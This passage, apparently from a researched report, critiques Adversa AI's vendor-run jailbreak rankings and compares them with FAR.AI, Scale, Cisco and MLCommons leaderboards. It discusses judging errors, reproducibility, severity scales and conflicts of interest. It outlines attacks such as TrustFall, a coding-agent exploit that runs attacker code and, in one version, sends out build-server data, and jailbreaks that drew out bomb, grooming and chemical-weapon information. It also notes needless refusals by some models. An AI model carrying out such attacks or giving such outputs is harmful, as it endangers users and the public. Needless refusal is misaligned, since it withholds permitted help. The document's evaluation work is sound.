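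| Claude Code's rules | Fixed version, 2.1.90 | Yes | Anthropic apparently fixed it |
| TrustFall | Claude Code 2.1.129; none for the other three agents | Yes | Anthropic declined the report |
| Grok data theft | Grok 4.5 Fast, according to Cyber Security News | No | xAI acknowledged the report |

A coding agent runs on the user's own computer and has a version number, so an outsider with the same version should see the same behaviour. Chance also matters less, because in the main TrustFall attack the attacker's program starts before the AI model does anything. The result doesn't depend on the model's answer, so one careful repetition would confirm that the attack works.

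Adversa published two versions of the TrustFall test. One works on all four agents and opens the computer's calculator to show harmlessly that a program has run. The other is for build servers and sends data from the server to an address the tester chooses. Adversa says its test involves "no exfiltration or network activity", which is true only of the calculator version.

Adversa AI withheld its working attack on Grok so that criminals could not copy it. This was reasonable while the flaw remained unfixed, but outsiders must either trust the company's video and description or build their own attack. With GPT-5, anyone could try the suggested wording and see whether a jailbreak worked, but that would not show which model had replied.

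Help Net Security described the TrustFall demonstration and interviewed Polyakov and Utevsky, but its article doesn't mention any attempt to repeat the test. The test is public, and its simplest form needs only a coding agent and a spare computer.

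## What do critics say of vendor-run jailbreak tests, and do other rankings do better?

Adversa AI's rankings seem to have drawn no signed critique, although something may exist in a forum or a security newsletter. The nearest thing in the press is an aside in The Register's *X's Grok AI is great* (2024). The reporter described how easily Adversa got answers out of Grok, then added that their accuracy was "another thing entirely". Critics have written about jailbreak testing in general and about the companies that sell it, and some of their objections fit Adversa much better than others.

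*ADVERSA*, a paper by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, could be confused with Adversa AI's work because of its name. It presents a framework for measuring how guardrails hold up over a long conversation. The researchers work at Montclair State University and Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, not at Adversa AI.

### Can anyone compare or repeat the results?

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* explains why readers often can't compare attack success rates. Testers differ in how many tries they allow, which questions they ask, and how they decide that an answer is harmful. Promptfoo estimates that these choices can change the rate for the same attack by 50 percentage points or more. Promptfoo is also a vendor, and the post promotes its testing tool. Much of the post's evidence comes from Chouldechova and colleagues.

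Judging errors can distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each give a forbidden answer half the time. For the first, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks clearly worse, even though the judge is right 80% of the time for both.

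The choice of questions also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten questions that one benchmark listed under political activities and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category on leading models.

Promptfoo lists nine questions that readers should ask about any success rate, and Adversa's 2024 ranking leaves at least five unanswered. It omits details on tries, settings and scoring, and does not identify whose policy defined a forbidden answer. Its choice of test prompts is better, since requests for help with bomb-making or grooming children are clearly not innocent. Adversa's 2025 prompt about starting a car without a key is more doubtful, because people who have lost their keys also ask about that.

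Another objection concerns closed models, which outsiders can use but not download or inspect. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that developers keep changing these models and may withdraw the version a tester used. Outsiders usually can't make a closed model give the same answer twice, and they can't see which filters surround it. In 2023, for example, researchers broke the largest closed models with attacks developed on open ones. Some of the closed models soon resisted those attacks, but it remained unclear whether their makers had fixed the weakness or only hidden it.

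Anyone who tests ChatGPT or Claude has this problem, not just Adversa. But Adversa could have avoided it with DeepSeek's R1, because anyone can download that model and outsiders could repeat a test on a specified copy for years. Adversa did not say whether it had tested a downloaded copy or DeepSeek's own chatbot.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to favour open models, well-documented attacks and narrow tasks with a clear right answer, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden key. They also raise a good objection to their own position, that simplified tests can miss what happens in practice. People testing by hand found that simple rewordings of forbidden requests got past most leading models, which automatic attacks had not revealed. This counts in Adversa's favour, because its testers also chose their jailbreaks by hand.

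Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference Def Con, has a more basic complaint. Fortune reported in February 2025 that he had called red teaming "B.S." in the conference's Hackers' Almanack, arguing that a small team, even one at Microsoft or Stanford, will always miss some use of a system. The same applies to a company that tries four attacks. This weakens a clean score such as Claude's 0/4, but it has no bearing on a jailbreak that worked.

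Cattell, who also founded an AI security startup, wanted a shared system for reporting and fixing AI flaws, like those for other software. Another response to the small-team problem is to invite more attackers. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a competition of this kind that the group ran with the company Gray Swan.

### Who gains from an alarming result?

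Schwinn and colleagues note that safety startups may have commercial interests tied to the defences they offer, and regard academics as free of such constraints. The second claim is too generous, because they also criticize academics for chasing record attack results on the newest closed models.

Adversa's announcements mix findings with advertising. When Polyakov told Tangermann about the leak of Grok 3's system prompt, he said that "our AI Red Teaming platform uncovered" it. The commercial interest is easier to see in the wording around the results, such as "fatal flaw" for GPT-5's router, than in the scores. In 2025 Adversa gave Claude and two OpenAI models a clean result, which it would not have done if it were determined to make every model look broken. Its commercial interest may also affect which tests it publishes, but outsiders can't check that.

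AI developers have the opposite interest. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers grade jailbreak reports by unpublished rules, and gain from playing down the results because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. For example, Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that one developer told his group a serious jailbreak was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as top priority.

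Adversa and Anthropic both had a commercial interest in their dispute over TrustFall. Anthropic was judging a report about its own product, and Adversa was promoting a finding about the kind of agent it sells protection for.

### The case for quick public tests

The main argument for tests like Adversa's is speed. Adversa published its GPT-4 and Grok 3 results within about a day of each release, when businesses were still deciding whether to use the models. A few successful jailbreaks are enough to warn those businesses, even if they are too few to rank the models.

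Official bodies also use very small tests. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots refused at first, but the testers then obtained information that the office judged viable for planning attacks.

Researchers also often have nowhere else to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of jailbreaks related to weapons, but only from people they have accepted and who agree not to publish without consent. Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical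 weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Publicity may be the best way to get a developer's attention in such cases, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that criminals could use a powerful jailbreak if it became public before a fix. Withholding the jailbreak's wording is a sensible compromise, but Adversa has not always withheld it. PC Gamer's reporter could try its 2023 jailbreak himself. The need for secrecy also can't explain most of the gaps in Adversa's rankings, because attackers would learn little from the number of tries, the model versions or the scoring rule.

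### What larger tests do differently

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measures much the same thing as Adversa's rankings, with far more evidence. FAR.AI broke jailbreaks down into building blocks, most of them already public, and combined these into about 1,500 attacks. It chose some combinations at random and others with the help of an in-house expert. It then ran the attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, using several hundred thousand prompts.

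According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI counted an answer only if the model had really complied, had addressed what the attacker wanted, and had covered points on a checklist for that request. Under a common older rule, an answer counted if its opening words signaled agreement. Gleave considers that rule broken because some newer models start by agreeing and then leave out the dangerous part. A checklist would also have helped Adversa decide when "some information" deserved a full point or only half.

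FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful questions in one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. (Adversa used the term for a jailbreak that works on several chatbots.) *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines each model's score as the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for the Claude and GPT models and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

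A yes-or-no score would hide much of this. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* said the group had jailbroken every model it had tried to test, so with enough effort all of them would score "yes". Adversa's 2025 ranking has this problem at the bottom, where R1, Kimi and Gemini all score 4/4 but may not be equally weak. FAR.AI's method can separate models that all break eventually. It estimates that jailbreaking Gemini costs up to five times as much as jailbreaking Grok, and that jailbreaking either of the two strongest models costs more than 200 times as much as jailbreaking Grok.

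The leaderboard has limits too. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and excluded those in which the tester reads a refusal, changes the prompt and tries again. Such attacks are realistic, and Adversa's smaller test included something like them when its testers pressed Grok with follow-ups in 2024.

FAR.AI's publicity also went a little beyond its results. It announced that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 had obtained harmful information "across every domain we tested". But *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, lists no universal biology jailbreaks among those found with expert guidance for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for Grok 4.3. Both statements can be true if, for example, the attack worked on some biology questions but fewer than 75%. The report also shows why one overall score can mislead, since Grok 4.5 improved in biology but not in the other four domains.

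Vendors can also run large tests. Scale, which sells data and testing to AI developers, used 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported violations on 44% of them for the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. If the prompts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 44% would extend only about two points either way.

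Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. They also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, while Adversa's tables omit such refusals. For a separate leaderboard, Scale Labs wrote its own definitions of harm and discloses that it ranks models only on what it classes as "high harm", so readers can judge that choice.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models and suggests publishing success rates for each type of attack with every model release. Adversa's tables already separate the types, but with only one example of each. F5 uses its own red-teaming product for its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so it has the same conflict of interest as Adversa.

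| Tester | What it does | Size of test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI | Sells security testing and protection | 4 attacks on each of 7 models | Number of successful attacks |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit that also tests models for developers | About 1,500 attacks, 4 models | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| Scale | Sells data and testing | 1,849 prompts on cyber misuse | Share of prompts that led to a violation |
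| Cisco | Sells security products | 15 models | Attack success rate for each type of attack |

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than in normal use. This distinguishes weak guardrails from missing ones, which Adversa's scores do not. But the difference could make a chatbot like the 2024 version of Grok look safer than it is. If a model already answers dangerous questions without a jailbreak, an attack can't make it much worse, so readers need the scores for both normal use and attacks.

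The research leaderboard *aiXamine* (2026) includes two models that Adversa had tested. Adversa reported that every approach worked on Grok 3, but Grok 3 averaged 66 out of 100 across ten tests of resistance to attack, with scores from 34 to 90. The attacks were different, so these scores don't contradict Adversa's results, but they do suggest that its handful of examples were among the harder attacks. A Claude 3.5 model, from the family that had one of the best scores in Adversa's 2025 ranking, scored worst of the 15 models listed for needless refusals. Its refusal scores ranged from 20 on one set of questions to 91 on another, so a ranking based on either set alone would have been very different.

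### Why independence does not end the dispute

FAR.AI has no security product to advertise in its rankings, but it has some ties to the industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that it tests unreleased models for many leading developers, which may include some of those it ranks. It also campaigns for its own minimum standard, which it wants governments to use when they buy AI systems.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected to the leaderboard's assessment of Gemini, saying the ranking was not a "comprehensive assessment" because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic, whose model had resisted the jailbreaks, credited its investment in safeguards.

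Shah's point is fair, and FAR.AI had already called the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". But Shah's point doesn't explain why Gemini failed against attacks that Claude and GPT withstood. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with existing defences, some of which other developers already use.

Severity is a bigger problem for Adversa, whose scores give the same point for advice on starting a car as for instructions on making a bomb. In June 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists its four criteria:

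- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attack with it requires
- how easily someone can find it

Many of Adversa's examples would probably score high for ease and low for what they add. The Register noted in 2024 that plenty of unfiltered models would answer dangerous questions anyway. Grok's grooming advice shows a weakness in the scale, because an answer can be deeply objectionable without giving anyone a new technical ability.

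Resilient Cyber also warned that a scale will lack credibility if it is owned and maintained by the companies whose models it rates. The newsletter's author prefers a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security organization, and acknowledges being a founding member of its scoring project. In November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system of this kind.
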